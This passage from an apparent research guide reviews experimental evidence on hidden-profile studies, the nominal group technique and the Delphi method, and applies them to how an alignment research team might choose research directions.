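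In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) ran a better test. They asked students to choose an airline pilot from four candidates, and recorded each student's preference before putting the students into groups of three. With four candidates, the three members of a group could each prefer a different wrong one.

| Before the discussion | Number of groups | Chose the best candidate |
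|---|---|---|
| All members favoured the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| Members disagreed and all were wrong | 46 | 26% |
| Members disagreed and one was right | 42 | 62% |
| All members had all the facts | 19 | 100% |

Groups whose members disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average, against 15 for those whose members agreed, and mentioned 71% of the available facts instead of 54%. One group whose members agreed didn't mention any facts. They compared preferences, found they matched and stopped. The success rate was the same whether a group held two opinions or three.

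Schulz-Hardt and colleagues conclude that disagreement helps even when every member is wrong. Groups whose members disagreed but were all wrong chose the best candidate 26% of the time, compared with 7% for groups that began by agreeing on a wrong one. Choosing at random among the four candidates would succeed 25% of the time, so the disagreement seems to have cancelled the harm from agreeing too soon without making the groups good at the task. Groups improved more when one member already favoured the best candidate, but the researchers could not assign those members entirely at random because few students preferred that candidate to begin with.

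An earlier experiment shows how easily the two effects can be confused. In *The dissemination of critical, unshared information in decision-making groups*, Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2001) had groups of three choose among three candidates. Half of the groups in which everyone preferred a different candidate chose correctly, compared with hardly any of the others. But in those groups, one member must already have preferred the right candidate. Klocke's later experiment found a benefit from disagreement only in the groups without training, and only by a lenient statistical standard.

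This is a reason for an alignment group to include people who really favour different methods, mostly because the group is then more likely to include someone with the right idea. It is a weaker reason to value disagreement in itself.

Many organisations assign disagreement instead, by telling someone to argue a case whether or not they believe it. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006), in *Information sampling and group decision making*, gave each member of a group one candidate to argue for. The groups discussed more of the facts that only one member knew, but their decisions were no better. Devil's advocates have done slightly better. Nicholson and colleagues report that Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013) found that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions but had more personal friction. Coffeng and colleagues are sceptical of that improvement because it appeared in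 a subset of only 25 groups.

Coffeng and colleagues also tried two procedures on their board members. In some groups, each member drew a card with a candidate's letter and led the discussion of that candidate's merits and faults. Other groups filled in a grid, marking every candidate as good or bad on each characteristic. Three of the 21 groups that used a procedure and reached a decision chose the best candidate, compared with five of the 21 that used neither. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. The procedures did make discussions longer and leave members more convinced that they had weighed the pros and cons properly.

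This does not prove that the procedures are useless. The experiment had 47 groups, five of which never agreed on a candidate, so it could have missed a moderate benefit. The researchers also assigned a procedure to every group at four regional meetings and to none at the other two, so any other difference between the meetings could have affected the comparison. For example, the groups without a procedure more often mixed supervisory and managing board members, although the researchers adjusted for that.

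The false reassurance is itself a problem, because researchers who have held a formal debate about probes may feel that they have considered the alternatives enough, and put off the two-week trial from which they would have learned more. Real disagreement might work better because the dissenter believes the objection and will keep raising it. That is only a guess, since these experiments differed in their tasks and participants and none compared the two kinds of disagreement directly.

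### Working from notes

Most hidden-profile experiments make people hand in their fact sheets before the discussion, so a group can fail because its members have forgotten facts. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes tested this in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*. Groups of four chose between political candidates and earned a dollar for each of the winner's merits, less 50 cents for each fault. Only 2 of the 18 groups that worked from memory chose the best candidate, compared with all 12 groups that kept their sheets.

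The researchers' explanation is that the group can correct a member who misremembers a fact everybody read, but not one who misremembers a fact that only they read. Mistakes that nobody can correct hurt the best candidate most, because each member read about only some of that candidate's merits. In a second experiment with far fewer facts, people remembered 85% of them correctly. Groups that pooled everything they remembered and made no mistakes should have succeeded 78% of the time, but the actual groups succeeded 35% of the time.

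The perfect score with sheets is a best case. Every group used its sheets in the last two rounds, after three rounds of practice from memory. The participants also had a checklist and knew what each fact was worth, so they only had to add up the values. An awkward fact is harder to explain away when its value is given. That may be why they did so much better than the people in Faulmüller and colleagues' experiment, who read all three lists and still mostly kept their first choice.

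A team can set out research findings side by side even though they don't have prices. In *Listing and Structuring of Discussion Content*, people who listed and organised all the facts about each option were more likely to identify both the best and the worst. The grid did not help the board members in Coffeng and colleagues' study, but they had to fill it in from memory and only eight groups used it. The honesty team could do better with almost no effort by drawing up a table of methods and evidence with the experiment logs open.

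Nicholson and colleagues list other measures that have improved decisions in at least one experiment. Groups did better when they had to rank every option instead of picking one, and when they knew which member was the expert on what. Nicholson and colleagues also tried asking groups to imagine that their decision had gone badly wrong and to work out why. These groups shared more information and made better decisions in a hiring task.

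### How closely a research team resembles the task

A group in a hidden-profile experiment usually knows that one option is best and that its members' facts together are enough to identify it. *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* (Stasser and Stewart, 1992) tested how much this knowledge matters. Students read a murder mystery, with the crucial clues divided among them, and met to name the culprit. Among groups that believed they had enough evidence to be sure, 67% named the right person, compared with 35% of groups that believed they would have to make a judgement on incomplete evidence. The groups that expected a definite answer also spent more of their discussion on the crucial clues.

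An alignment team choosing a research direction is more like the groups that thought they had to make a judgement. The team's evidence often doesn't settle which method is best, and a leader who said it did would mislead the team. But the leader can pick out smaller questions that do have answers, such as whether the graders ever look up a reference. A team that sets out to solve a question like that may consider more carefully what its members know.

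Experimenters also arrange the facts so that the ones everyone knows are misleading. When the shared facts give a fair picture, going along with the majority is quick and usually right. In Faulmüller and colleagues' comparison group, whose first list already pointed to the best candidate, 76% chose that candidate in the end. No one knows how often research teams face misleading facts. If they rarely do, procedures for pooling information will mostly waste time.

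There is some reason to think this pattern isn't rare. A research team's shared knowledge comes largely from published papers, and researchers are more likely to publish a method that worked than one that didn't, so often only the people who saw a failure know about it. Everyone on the honesty team may have read the same four papers in which probes worked, while each member remembers two probe failures that the others don't know about. That would be the same pattern as candidate A, with four shared merits and six scattered faults.

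In other ways a research team is better off than the groups in these experiments. It can look things up, take weeks over a decision and run a trial when the known facts don't settle the question. It can also add an option that nobody brought to the meeting, which the students choosing a pilot could not. But its members may disagree about how much each fact should count, and a junior researcher may be reluctant to mention a failure that embarrasses a senior one. The organisers of an agenda workshop could reduce this reluctance by asking every participant to send them, before the meeting, one negative result that the others probably haven't seen, and then circulating the results without names.

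## Writing ideas alone before discussing them: the nominal group technique

If every participant sends in a result before a workshop, everyone has contributed something before the arguing starts. The nominal group technique (NGT) does the same with proposals, within a single meeting. The management researchers Delbecq and Van de Ven described it in 1971. Its name refers to the opening stage, when people sit in one room but work separately, so they are a group in name only.

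### The steps

Practitioners use several versions of the technique, which Burton (1987) compares in *The Acute Susceptibility of Nominal Grouping to Negativity*. All begin with each member silently writing a list of answers to the question. The facilitator then goes round the table, taking one idea at a time from each person and writing it where everyone can see it, until the lists run out. Members may add ideas prompted by someone else's and ask what an idea means, but they may not argue about it.

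The shortest version goes straight from this shared list to a private vote. Each member picks the five best ideas and ranks them, and the facilitator gives five points to a first choice, four to a second, down to one for a fifth. In a longer version, the group discusses the list before voting and can combine, drop or add ideas. The longest version has one vote before the discussion and another after it. For groups of 20 or more, Burton recommends splitting into subgroups of seven to ten people until the first vote is over.

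A team that votes only after a discussion cannot tell whether the discussion changed anyone's mind. Voting beforehand as well takes perhaps five more minutes and records what members thought before they heard one another.

### Why people have more ideas alone

In the 1950s the advertising executive Alex Osborn popularised brainstorming, in which a group calls out as many ideas as it can and nobody may criticise them. Osborn claimed that the average person thinks of twice as many ideas in a group as alone. Psychologists tested this by comparing the ideas from brainstorming groups with the pooled ideas, minus duplicates, of the same number of people working separately. They call the people working separately a "nominal group". Its members never meet, so these experiments bear on NGT's silent writing but not on its later steps.

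Osborn was wrong that people produce more ideas in groups. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 comparisons between groups and the same number of people working alone. The people working alone produced more ideas in 18 of them, and the four that found no difference all used pairs. *From Quantity to Quality* (Rietzschel, 2005), drawing on later overviews including Mullen, Johnson and Salas (1991), reports that people working alone can easily produce twice as many ideas, and that the gap widens as groups get larger.

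To find out why, Diehl and Stroebe asked 60 psychology students, in groups of four, how Germany could reduce unemployment. Some groups talked face to face. In others, each student sat in a separate room with a microphone and a panel of lights that showed when someone else was speaking. Some of these students had to wait for the lights to go off before speaking, and others could ignore them.

| How the four students worked | Average number of different ideas |
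|---|---|
| Face to face | 56 |
| Separate rooms, waiting their turn, hearing each other | 38 |
| Separate rooms, waiting their turn, hearing nothing | 46 |
| Separate rooms, free to ignore the lights | 103 |
| Alone, with no lights | 106 |

Having to wait cut the number of ideas by about half, even when students had nothing to listen to, an effect known as production blocking. Each average comes from only three sets of students, but the gap between waiting and not waiting is far too large to be due to chance. The groups also had time to spare, since talk filled only 73% of the face-to-face sessions. Diehl and Stroebe suggest that people can hold only a few ideas in mind, so they stop thinking of new ones while waiting to speak, and that people relax when others can fill the silence. Writing removes the wait. Diehl and Stroebe recommend that people develop ideas alone and then meet to evaluate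 them, which is almost what NGT prescribes.

Fear of judgment also reduces the number of ideas, though it may not explain why groups do worse. In another of Diehl and Stroebe's experiments, 36 students worked alone and produced about 47 ideas per topic, but only about 26 when they believed that judges were listening or that psychology classes would watch a recording. But in an experiment that added the same threat to both groups and individuals, the gap between them did not shrink significantly. That experiment had only 16 sets of students, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

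This is a problem for NGT, because members know while they write that they will soon read their lists to colleagues. Silent writing therefore removes the wait to speak more completely than it removes the fear of judgment. In an older experiment by Collaros and Anderson, people produced the fewest ideas when they believed that everyone else in the group had experience of such sessions. They may have felt inhibited or thought the others could manage without them. A new researcher among well-known ones would have both reasons to keep quiet, and so might be affected most.

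Silent writing should also protect people from fixation, the narrowing of a person's ideas after seeing an example or an earlier solution. Burton lists this among NGT's advantages but did not test it. In the experiment with the lights, students who heard one another's ideas produced somewhat fewer than students who heard nothing, though the difference could be due to chance. This is only indirect evidence, because counting ideas doesn't show whether they became more alike. Ten variations on a probe count as ten ideas. Silent writing also doesn't protect people from their own first thought. Rietzschel notes that most people asked to list uses for a brick start with building something, even without an example to copy.

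In some conditions, seeing other people's ideas seems to do no harm. In *The Effects of Interaction Frequency on the Productivity and Satisfaction*, Connolly and Jessup had business students type solutions to a parking problem. Groups of three that swapped files every two minutes produced about 30 distinct ideas, while three people working alone produced 24, but the difference was not significant. Groups that swapped every ten minutes produced 17. The comparison with people working alone is shaky, because the researchers assembled 30 groups of them from the output of 12 students. Connolly and Jessup also describe earlier experiments in which computer-linked groups of more than about a dozen people beat the same number working separately. A workshop of 25 might therefore do well to have everyone type into a shared document at once, which also removes the wait.

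All these participants answered questions on which anyone can have dozens of opinions. An alignment researcher may need the whole fifteen minutes to work out one experiment. An interruption might then do more harm, but the researcher might also need a fact from a colleague to think of the experiment at all. NGT's silent step probably helps most when every member already understands the question.

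### Trials of the whole technique

In the trial that advocates of NGT cite most often, Van de Ven and Delbecq (1974) compared NGT with interacting groups and the Delphi method. They counted ideas and asked members how satisfied they were, and NGT did better than interacting groups on both measures. The trial cannot show that NGT leads to better decisions, because the problem had no known answer and they did not measure the quality of the ideas. The finding on satisfaction is also uncertain, since Burton cites one later experiment that found no difference and another in which members of interacting groups were more satisfied.

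*A Study of Comparative Effectiveness of Problem-Solving Technologies* (Chanin, Wulwick and Shapiro, 1984) came closer to measuring quality. In it, 24 teams of business students ran competing companies in a simulation, with six teams using each of four procedures. Only two of the six NGT teams finished in the top half of their industry, compared with all six that debated rival plans, three that used a devil's advocate, and one that used a shortened Delphi.

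Members of the debating teams also began by working alone. They wrote conflicting plans, argued for them in a structured debate and then combined them into one. If the result is sound, the NGT teams fell behind after the silent stage, when they listed their plans and voted on them instead of testing them against each other. The result calls for caution because Chanin had helped to develop the winning procedure, the game was simple, and only six teams used each procedure. Experiments on assigned disagreement have also had mixed results, as the hidden-profile studies showed.

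Combining discussion with the nominal process seems to build a commitment that voting alone does not. *Effectiveness of Nominal and Interacting Group Decision Processes* reports a trial with nine planning teams made up of research and marketing staff. The nominal process alone brought their ratings into agreement but didn't make them feel jointly committed to the plan. Free discussion alone produced neither agreement nor commitment, while teams that used both methods reached both. An agenda that several laboratories have to carry out needs that commitment, and a private vote will probably not produce it.

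### More ideas but no better choices

Osborn expected that a group with more ideas would end up with a better one. Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe (2006), in *Productivity is not enough*, tested this by having people select ideas as well as generate them. Students in Amsterdam suggested improvements to their psychology course and then picked the four they thought best, either in groups of three or alone. A trained rater scored every idea from one to five for originality and feasibility.

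| | Three people working alone | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 57 | 27 |
| Ideas above average on both scores | 13 | 4 |
| Originality of the favourite three | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Feasibility of the favourite three | 3.9 | 3.8 |

The people working alone had three times as many good ideas as the groups, but having more good ideas to choose from did not lead to better choices. In both conditions, the ideas people chose were about as good as a random draw from the list. People were still satisfied with their choices, and the groups were more satisfied than the individuals.

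NGT members vote on everyone's ideas, while the students in this experiment chose only from their own. Rietzschel describes two experiments much closer to NGT, in which people produced ideas alone and then chose together from the pooled list. Putman and Paulus (2003) found that these groups chose more original ideas than groups that had talked throughout, but Faure (2004) found no difference in the quality of the ideas chosen. Girotra and colleagues (2010) studied hybrid groups, whose members worked alone before working together. These groups' ratings of their ideas agreed only very weakly with those of independent judges, while the ratings of groups that talked throughout did not agree with the judges' at all. NGT may therefore improve the choice a little, but the evidence is too weak to count on it.

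People choose badly partly because they prefer feasible ideas to original ones (Stroebe, Nijstad and Rietzschel, 2014, *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups*). In his thesis, Rietzschel tested several remedies on people choosing alone, and most failed. Telling people to look for ideas that were both original and feasible did not help. People who crossed out the weak ideas first kept a longer shortlist, of ten ideas instead of six, but their final choice was no better. Rating every idea before choosing did not make the choices more original either.

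Students picked more original ideas when the instructions named a single criterion. When Rietzschel gave students 50 ideas and told them to pick the most creative, their choices averaged 2.8 for originality. The average was 2.0 for students told to pick "the best" and 2.2 for the whole list. In a further experiment, students choosing among their own ideas also picked more original ones when the instructions stressed originality. Those ideas were no less feasible, but the students were less happy with their choices.

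An alignment team can replace "Which idea is best?" with a single question that fits its purpose. The team doesn't want originality for its own sake, because a method can be original, feasible and wrong. The honesty team might instead vote on which idea would help it learn the most about how often the model gives false answers that graders accept. Nobody has tested whether such a question improves choices as the instruction about creativity did. It might not, because an informative experiment is harder to recognise than an unusual idea.

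### What a minute of criticism costs

Discussion can change a good first vote for poor reasons. Burton tested this with 28 students who used the five-step version to find ways of improving campus parking. After the first vote, Burton secretly asked two students to criticise two moderately popular ideas, ranked fifth and sixth. In the second vote, the two ideas dropped to eighth and ninth. Earlier that day, a group of 41 students with no planted critics had ranked the same ideas third and fifth.

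Across all the ideas, each minute of praise was associated with an average gain of 3.06 points, and each minute of criticism with an average loss of 4.66. That loss is nearly as large as the one an idea takes when a voter who had ranked it first no longer ranks it at all. An idea would need about a minute and a half of praise to make up for a minute of criticism.

These figures are less reliable than they look, partly because they come from a single session. Burton arranged the criticism of only two ideas. Students may have criticised the others for longer because those ideas were worse, in which case the second vote would reflect the ideas' faults, as it should after a discussion. The two planted critics provide stronger evidence, because Burton chose average ideas for them to criticise and those ideas still fell in the second vote.

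Burton considers dropping the discussion altogether, especially when a chief executive or a noted expert is in the room. For a research team this would be a mistake, because criticism can contain facts the others need, such as that a probe failed on the last two models. The team has to let members share these facts while limiting how much speaking time alone affects the decision.

### When everyone writes the same list

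Silent writing draws out what members know, so it cannot help much if they all know the same things. Burton's two test ideas qualified for the experiment because all four subgroups had listed them independently.

Suppose seven researchers each list six methods. If each of them picked at random from 20 plausible methods, the combined list would contain about 18 of them:

20 × (1 − 0.7⁷) = 18.4

If all seven instead drew on the same eight methods from the papers they had read in training, their list could never have more than eight methods, however long they wrote. If all seven wrote "probe", it would also look as if they had each thought of it independently.

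The facilitator can invite someone from another field and ask everyone to include one idea they think nobody else will write. Adding suggestions from a language model might also widen the list, unless the model was trained on the same papers the group has read. The NGT trials don't directly support any of these steps.

### How the vote can bury a strong idea

The scoring rule favors ideas that everyone finds acceptable. Suppose the seven members of the honesty team have to choose among six ideas. Two members rank trick questions first, and the other five leave that idea off their ballots. All seven rank checking citations third.

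| Idea | First (5) | Second (4) | Third (3) | Fourth (2) | Fifth (1) | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check citations | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 21 |
| Probe | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 20 |
| Better graders | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 19 |
| Reword questions and compare answers | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 19 |
| Second model as critic | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 16 |
| Trick questions | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Checking citations wins with 21 points, and trick questions come last with 10, although no idea got more first-place votes. This may be a fair outcome when a decision needs everyone's goodwill, but it can be a bad one when the group is choosing a method. The two supporters of trick questions may be right, like the lone members who favoured the best candidate in the pilot-selection experiment.

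The result could also change easily. Burton found a loss of 4.66 points per minute of criticism, but with 28 voters. If the effect is proportional to the number of voters, an idea would lose about 1.2 points a minute with seven, and one minute spent criticising citation checks would make the probe the winner. Counting only first places would produce a three-way tie. The team learns more from the whole table than from the totals alone.

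### A 90-minute session for an alignment team

A team of about seven can fit the two-vote version into an hour and a half if it keeps the list short. Bitsch, Ferris and Lee (2009), in *Extension Teams Collecting Industry-Specific Stakeholder Input*, ran seven sessions of a modified NGT for Michigan's dairy industry, with about ten people in each. The groups listed 103 items on average and needed about an hour to clarify and merge them. That is roughly 35 seconds an item, so a list of 21 would take about 12 minutes.

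The plan below assumes a facilitator with no stake in the outcome. "Tested" means that someone has compared results with and without the safeguard, though never among alignment researchers.

| Minutes | What the team does | Safeguard | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–8 | Reads a one-page memo on the question | The memo proposes no solution | Inferred |
| 8–20 | Writes ideas in silence, one to a card | Nobody waits to speak | Tested, for the number of ideas |
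| 20–34 | Hands in three cards each, which the facilitator reads out without names | Authors do not have to defend their ideas, and one card holds an idea the writer expects nobody else to have | Inferred |
| 34–46 | Clarifies the wording and merges duplicates | The list stops at 21 ideas | Inferred from the dairy sessions |
| 46–51 | Votes in private | The ballot asks one specific question | Tested, for originality only |
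| 51–75 | Discusses six ideas for four minutes each | Each idea gets two minutes for and two against | Inferred |
| 75–80 | Votes again in private | The facilitator shows both votes together | Inferred |
| 80–90 | Picks one idea to pursue and one to try out | An idea with two first places cannot drop out without a trial or a stated reason | Inferred |

Twelve minutes of writing should be enough for questions like those in the experiments, since people working alone in Diehl and Stroebe's 15-minute sessions had produced more than 90% of their ideas by then. A team with a harder question could send out the memo the day before and ask people to bring their cards. The cards that nobody hands in should go into the notes, because people who are poor at picking their best ideas will sometimes hold back a good one.

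The team discusses the top five ideas from the first vote and a sixth that at least two people ranked first. If several ideas qualify for sixth place, the team can make room by shortening each discussion by a minute. In the honesty team's vote, this rule would keep the trick questions, which would otherwise have been dropped before anyone explained them.

Equal time for praise and criticism is the least certain of these safeguards. It stops one persistent critic from getting an idea rejected by talking at length, but it could also give a trivial objection the same weight as a fatal one. The facilitator can reduce this risk by writing down each factual claim and asking who can check it. If support for an idea then drops sharply between the two votes, the team can look for the fact that changed people's minds. If it finds none, it has good reason to go back to the first vote.

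The last ten minutes of the session matter most for preventing premature convergence, because nothing earlier shows whether the winning method works. If the honesty team chose to check citations, one member could still spend two days writing 50 trick questions and counting how many false answers the graders accept. If the count was high, the team would reconsider its choice before spending months on it.

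## Anonymous rounds of expert judgment: the Delphi method

Members of an NGT session vote in private, but they still discuss the ideas face to face, so a senior researcher or persistent critic can sway the second vote. The Delphi method avoids this by replacing the meeting with rounds of anonymous questionnaires. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed it in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Barrett and Heale's *What are Delphi studies?* reports that the two wanted experts to think independently and form an opinion gradually, without confronting one another.

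### The rounds

Rowe and Wright, in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, describe a classical version that starts with an open question. Panellists write whatever they think matters, and the organiser merges their answers into a single list. In the second round, the panellists rate each item or estimate a number for it. The organiser then sends back the median (the middle answer) and the quartiles (the limits of the middle half of the answers), and panellists may revise their answers. Those whose answers lie outside the middle half may have to give a reason, which the others read without learning who wrote it. The rounds continue until the answers stop changing much, and the final result is the average of the last round's answers, with every panellist weighted equally.

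Barrett and Heale describe a study of nursing errors that used a short form of this method. Its 25 experts listed every human cause of error they could think of, then scored the resulting 28 causes for importance. Fatigue, heavy workload and poor communication scored highest.

Panellists' answers can stabilise without agreeing, and panellists may have good grounds for their differences. Rowe and Wright think it would be a mistake to add rounds to try to force agreement, and suggest that three rounds of rating are usually enough. In one experiment, accuracy improved until the fourth round and then levelled off, while in another it peaked at the third and then fell.

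Some organisers want a Delphi to bring out disagreement. Murray Turoff, an information-systems researcher, proposed the policy Delphi in 1970 for questions on which informed people can reasonably differ. The organiser looks for the best argument for each position and can stop once the positions are clear. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) used this method with 29 European experts on AI policy. In the first round, the researchers looked for the issues on which the experts disagreed most. They then graded each item as having high, medium or low consensus. The policy Delphi suits a research agenda better than the classical Delphi if nobody can say in advance which approach will work, as in Maier's example of disease control.

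### Accuracy on questions with known answers

In a 1999 review, Rowe and Wright counted experiments that compared Delphi with other methods. Delphi panels were more accurate than a simple average of separate judgements in 12 studies, less accurate in two, and tied in two. They beat interacting groups in five studies, lost in one, and tied in two. In one further study, each method did better on a different kind of question. Delphi did not consistently beat other structured methods. The nominal group technique did better in two comparisons and Delphi in one, while three found no notable difference.

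These counts make the evidence look stronger than it is. Only five of the 12 wins over simple averages were clear, and two of those may come from the same data. In the other seven, Delphi did better only on some questions or by a margin that could be due to chance. One of the five wins over interacting groups is the trial by Van de Ven and Delbecq, which could not test accuracy, as described earlier. However, one of the ties was hardly a fair test, because all the panellists had the same information and so had nothing to learn from each other.

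In most of these experiments, panellists estimated a number that somebody could look up or wait for, such as the diameter of Jupiter or the score of a football game. Averaging works well on such questions because some people guess too high and others too low, so their errors partly cancel. Panellists choosing a research direction can also give scores, such as 8 out of 9 for probes and 6 for trick questions, but averaging those scores will never produce a method that nobody listed. New methods can come only from the open first round, which the experiments in Rowe and Wright's review left out.

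Accuracy may also depend on how much the panel knows about the subject. In a 1971 experiment, staff of a computing company and naval personnel became more accurate over the rounds on questions from their own field and less accurate on other questions. An alignment panel can probably judge whether a probe will work on this year's models, but judging whether it will work on far more capable ones may be outside everybody's field.

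*The impacts of Delphi communication structure* (Cho, 2003) provides better evidence about new ideas. In this experiment, student groups of 5 or 6 and of 10 to 12 worked on a web discussion board and either followed a Delphi procedure or organised themselves. The Delphi groups produced more ideas, but the quality of the final reports seemed to depend more on members who took on coordinating the others. In the business game described earlier, teams that used a shortened Delphi did poorly. An agenda workshop could therefore reasonably use Delphi to collect research directions, but would still need people to turn them into a plan.

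### Agreement without learning

Panellists' answers nearly always move closer together over the rounds. The panellists may have learned from each other, or they may just have followed the majority. In *Delphi Critique*, Sackman (1975) argued that they were usually following the majority. He worked at RAND himself and had examined about 150 Delphi studies.

Sackman compared Delphi to an experiment from the 1930s in which people sat in a dark room and judged how far a point of light moved. The light was fixed and only seemed to move, but people who heard each other's estimates soon converged on a shared figure. He thought a Delphi median had the same effect, because panellists took it for the correct answer, and those who held out eventually gave in to avoid another tedious round. He called the result "specious consensus". He also objected that most published studies left out the first-round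 spread, which could be enormous. In one study, first-round estimates of the average value of a certain kind of electronic payment ranged from one cent to $100. He wanted companies and governments to stop using the method until experiments had established that it worked.

The experiments that Rowe and Wright counted provide part of the answer to this. If everyone simply moved part of the way towards the median, the median would stay where it was. Where it became more accurate, people who were further from the truth must have moved more than people who were close to it. This argument is weaker for studies that report a mean, which can improve just because a few wild guesses have moved closer to the rest.

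But Rowe and Wright also give Sackman some support. In experiments with a comparison group that answered again without feedback, the feedback was useless or even harmful. Some of Delphi's advantage may therefore come from thinking about a question twice, which people can do without a panel.

One of those experiments shows that people can grow more confident without becoming more accurate. In *A Test of the Nominal and Delphi Techniques*, Boje and Murnighan (1978) had 324 students answer four questions three times, including how many dollar bills weigh a pound. Between rounds, Delphi members read one another's estimates, each with a supporting fact or reason. Everyone grew more confident, but the Delphi and NGT groups' estimates drifted away from the right answers, while the estimates of people who reconsidered alone moved closer. The drift is weak evidence because it disappeared when the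 researchers measured the size of the errors differently.

Murphy, Sanderson and colleagues (1998) reviewed 177 publications for Britain's health service in *Consensus development methods, and their use in clinical guideline development*. They found clear evidence that repeated rating brings people's judgements closer together, but could not tell whether it makes the group's decision more accurate. Convergence in a Delphi study of alignment would therefore be weak evidence of which method works.

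### Sending back reasons instead of medians

Organisers can reduce this problem by sending panellists each other's reasons instead of averages. In 1996 Rowe and Wright compared panels that saw only averages, panels that saw only the other members' reasons, and panels that answered again without feedback. People who read reasons changed their forecasts least often, but their changes tended to move them towards the truth, and their accuracy improved the most. People in the other two conditions made larger changes that did not tend to make them more accurate.

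Sackman reports that Dalkey found that showing participants only the medians produced as much consensus as showing them medians with reasons. The two results suggest that an organiser who judges feedback by how much agreement it produces will see no point in collecting reasons, even though reasons are what help people correct their mistakes.

Exchanging reasons helps only if somebody has a good one. The students in Boje and Murnighan's experiment exchanged reasons too, but probably few of them knew much about the size of Jupiter. Some tried to sway the others by mentioning an astronomy course or a job handling money in a bank, so anonymity does not stop people from claiming authority. Rowe and Wright recommend collecting a reason from every panellist, not only from those with unusual answers, because two people can give the same rating for different reasons.

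### How a median can conceal a split

Suppose five panellists rate how useful probes are for telling whether a model is honest, from 1 (useless) to 9 (essential). They answer 1, 2, 8, 9 and 9. The two low raters have each seen a probe fail on a newer model, and the other three have not. If the organiser reports only the median of 8, the panel can't tell that two of its members think the method is nearly worthless.

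The table shows what could happen in the next round if the organiser sends back that median and nothing else.

| | First rating | The two low raters give way | The two low raters drop out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 1, 2, 8, 9, 9 | 7, 7, 8, 9, 9 | 8, 9, 9 |
| Median | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| Mean | 5.8 | 8.0 | 8.7 |
| Share rating probes 7 or higher | 60% | 100% | 100% |

Agreement rises from 60% to 100% in both cases, although nobody has learned anything about probes. If the organiser had sent round the two failures instead, the other three might have lowered their ratings, or one of them might have explained that both failures came from the same bug.

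Dropout on this scale does happen. In a study of nurses' skills that Barrett and Heale describe, 29 nurse practitioners evaluated a draft and only 15 of them later confirmed the final version. Nobody knows whether the people who leave such panels are the worst judges or, as Rowe and Wright suggest, the busiest or most impatient. An organiser can at least check whether the last ratings from those who left differed from everyone else's.

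Whether a panel has reached consensus also depends on how much agreement the organiser requires. Barrett and Heale found recommendations ranging from 51% to 100%, and cite a review of studies in nurse education, fewer than half of which had set a level in advance. The 60% in the example would count as consensus at the lowest of these levels, but not at the 80% that *Guidance List for repOrting Bibliometric AnaLyses (GLOBAL)* (2026) required when its panel chose what a guideline for studies of publication data should contain. In that project, any item that reached the threshold in the first round was final, which saves time but means that dissenters cannot change the result by explaining their views afterwards.

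A measure of spread does not always solve the problem. *Towards an Understanding of Developer Experience-Driven Transparency in Software Ecosystems* (2025) stopped its rounds when the quartiles were at most one point apart and the standard deviation was no more than 1.5. It counted an item as agreed if more than 51% of the experts scored it 4 or 5. If eight members of a 20-person panel answer 5, eight answer 4, two answer 2 and two answer 1, the quartiles are 4 and 5, the standard deviation is about 1.3, and 80% agree. The item passes every test, even though a fifth of the panel rejects it.

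### Delphi studies of AI

The largest recent example is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for three rounds between September and November 2025. Of these, 214 (79%) completed all three. The panel judged 24 risks, estimating, among other things, how likely each was to cause a catastrophe within five years. Between rounds the experts saw histograms of the answers and one another's written reasons, with summaries written by AI, a much better form of feedback than a median.

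The form was pre-filled with people's earlier answers, which saved them work but also made it easiest to leave an answer unchanged. The main article gives the panel's judgements but not how far they moved between rounds, so readers cannot tell from it whether the reasons changed anyone's mind. Somebody could check this using the public data.

The panel's averages can hide disagreement. For the risk that AI systems pursue goals that conflict with human ones, the average chance of catastrophe was about 17% if companies and governments did nothing new. A panel in which half the members said 0% and the other half 34% would have produced the same figure. The real answers were less extreme, but the written reasons show a split. Some experts thought such a failure unlikely but potentially sudden and catastrophic, while others doubted that current systems could have goals of their own at all. Saeri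 and colleagues report that experts differed most over how likely the worst outcomes were, and say that Delphi "exposes rather than resolves" these disagreements.

Their rule for consensus on who was vulnerable or responsible was stricter than most. At least 90% of answers had to lie within one point of the median. More than 60% also had to be exactly on the median according to the main article, but the supplement gives this threshold as more than 50%, so an item with 55% on the median could pass only under the supplement's version.

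The organisers also wrote the list of risks and the scale of harm. The scale covered ten kinds of harm but not harm to AI systems themselves, yet the experts had to use it to rate risks to AI welfare. Their comments showed that they found this difficult. Saeri and colleagues left the item out of their charts and warned readers not to treat its low ratings as a sign that the risk is unimportant. The organisers had tested the survey on six people beforehand. An open first round would have given all 272 experts a chance to object to the categories before anyone used them.

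The choice of panel members also affects what a panel concludes. Some of the experts had nominated themselves, and only 163 of the 826 whom the researchers invited through trackable channels completed the survey. Saeri and colleagues think volunteers may worry more about AI than the wider field does. Murphy and colleagues found clear evidence of a related bias in medicine, where specialists tend to favour the treatments they know best. Even if it ran its rounds carefully, a panel made up mostly of people who build probes would probably recommend probes.

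A different problem with small expert panels is the amount of work they require. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) used nine cybersecurity experts and two rounds. One of its models, of ransomware attacks on smaller companies, needed 50 estimates from each expert, each with a range and a reason. Two rounds would make that 100 per expert, and the process takes weeks or months. Its companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes the procedure. Experts estimate alone, discuss the points on which they differ most, and estimate again. They do not have to agree or even change their first answer. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) avoids this workload by using language models as both the experts and the organiser, though if one model plays all the experts, they may share its blind spots.

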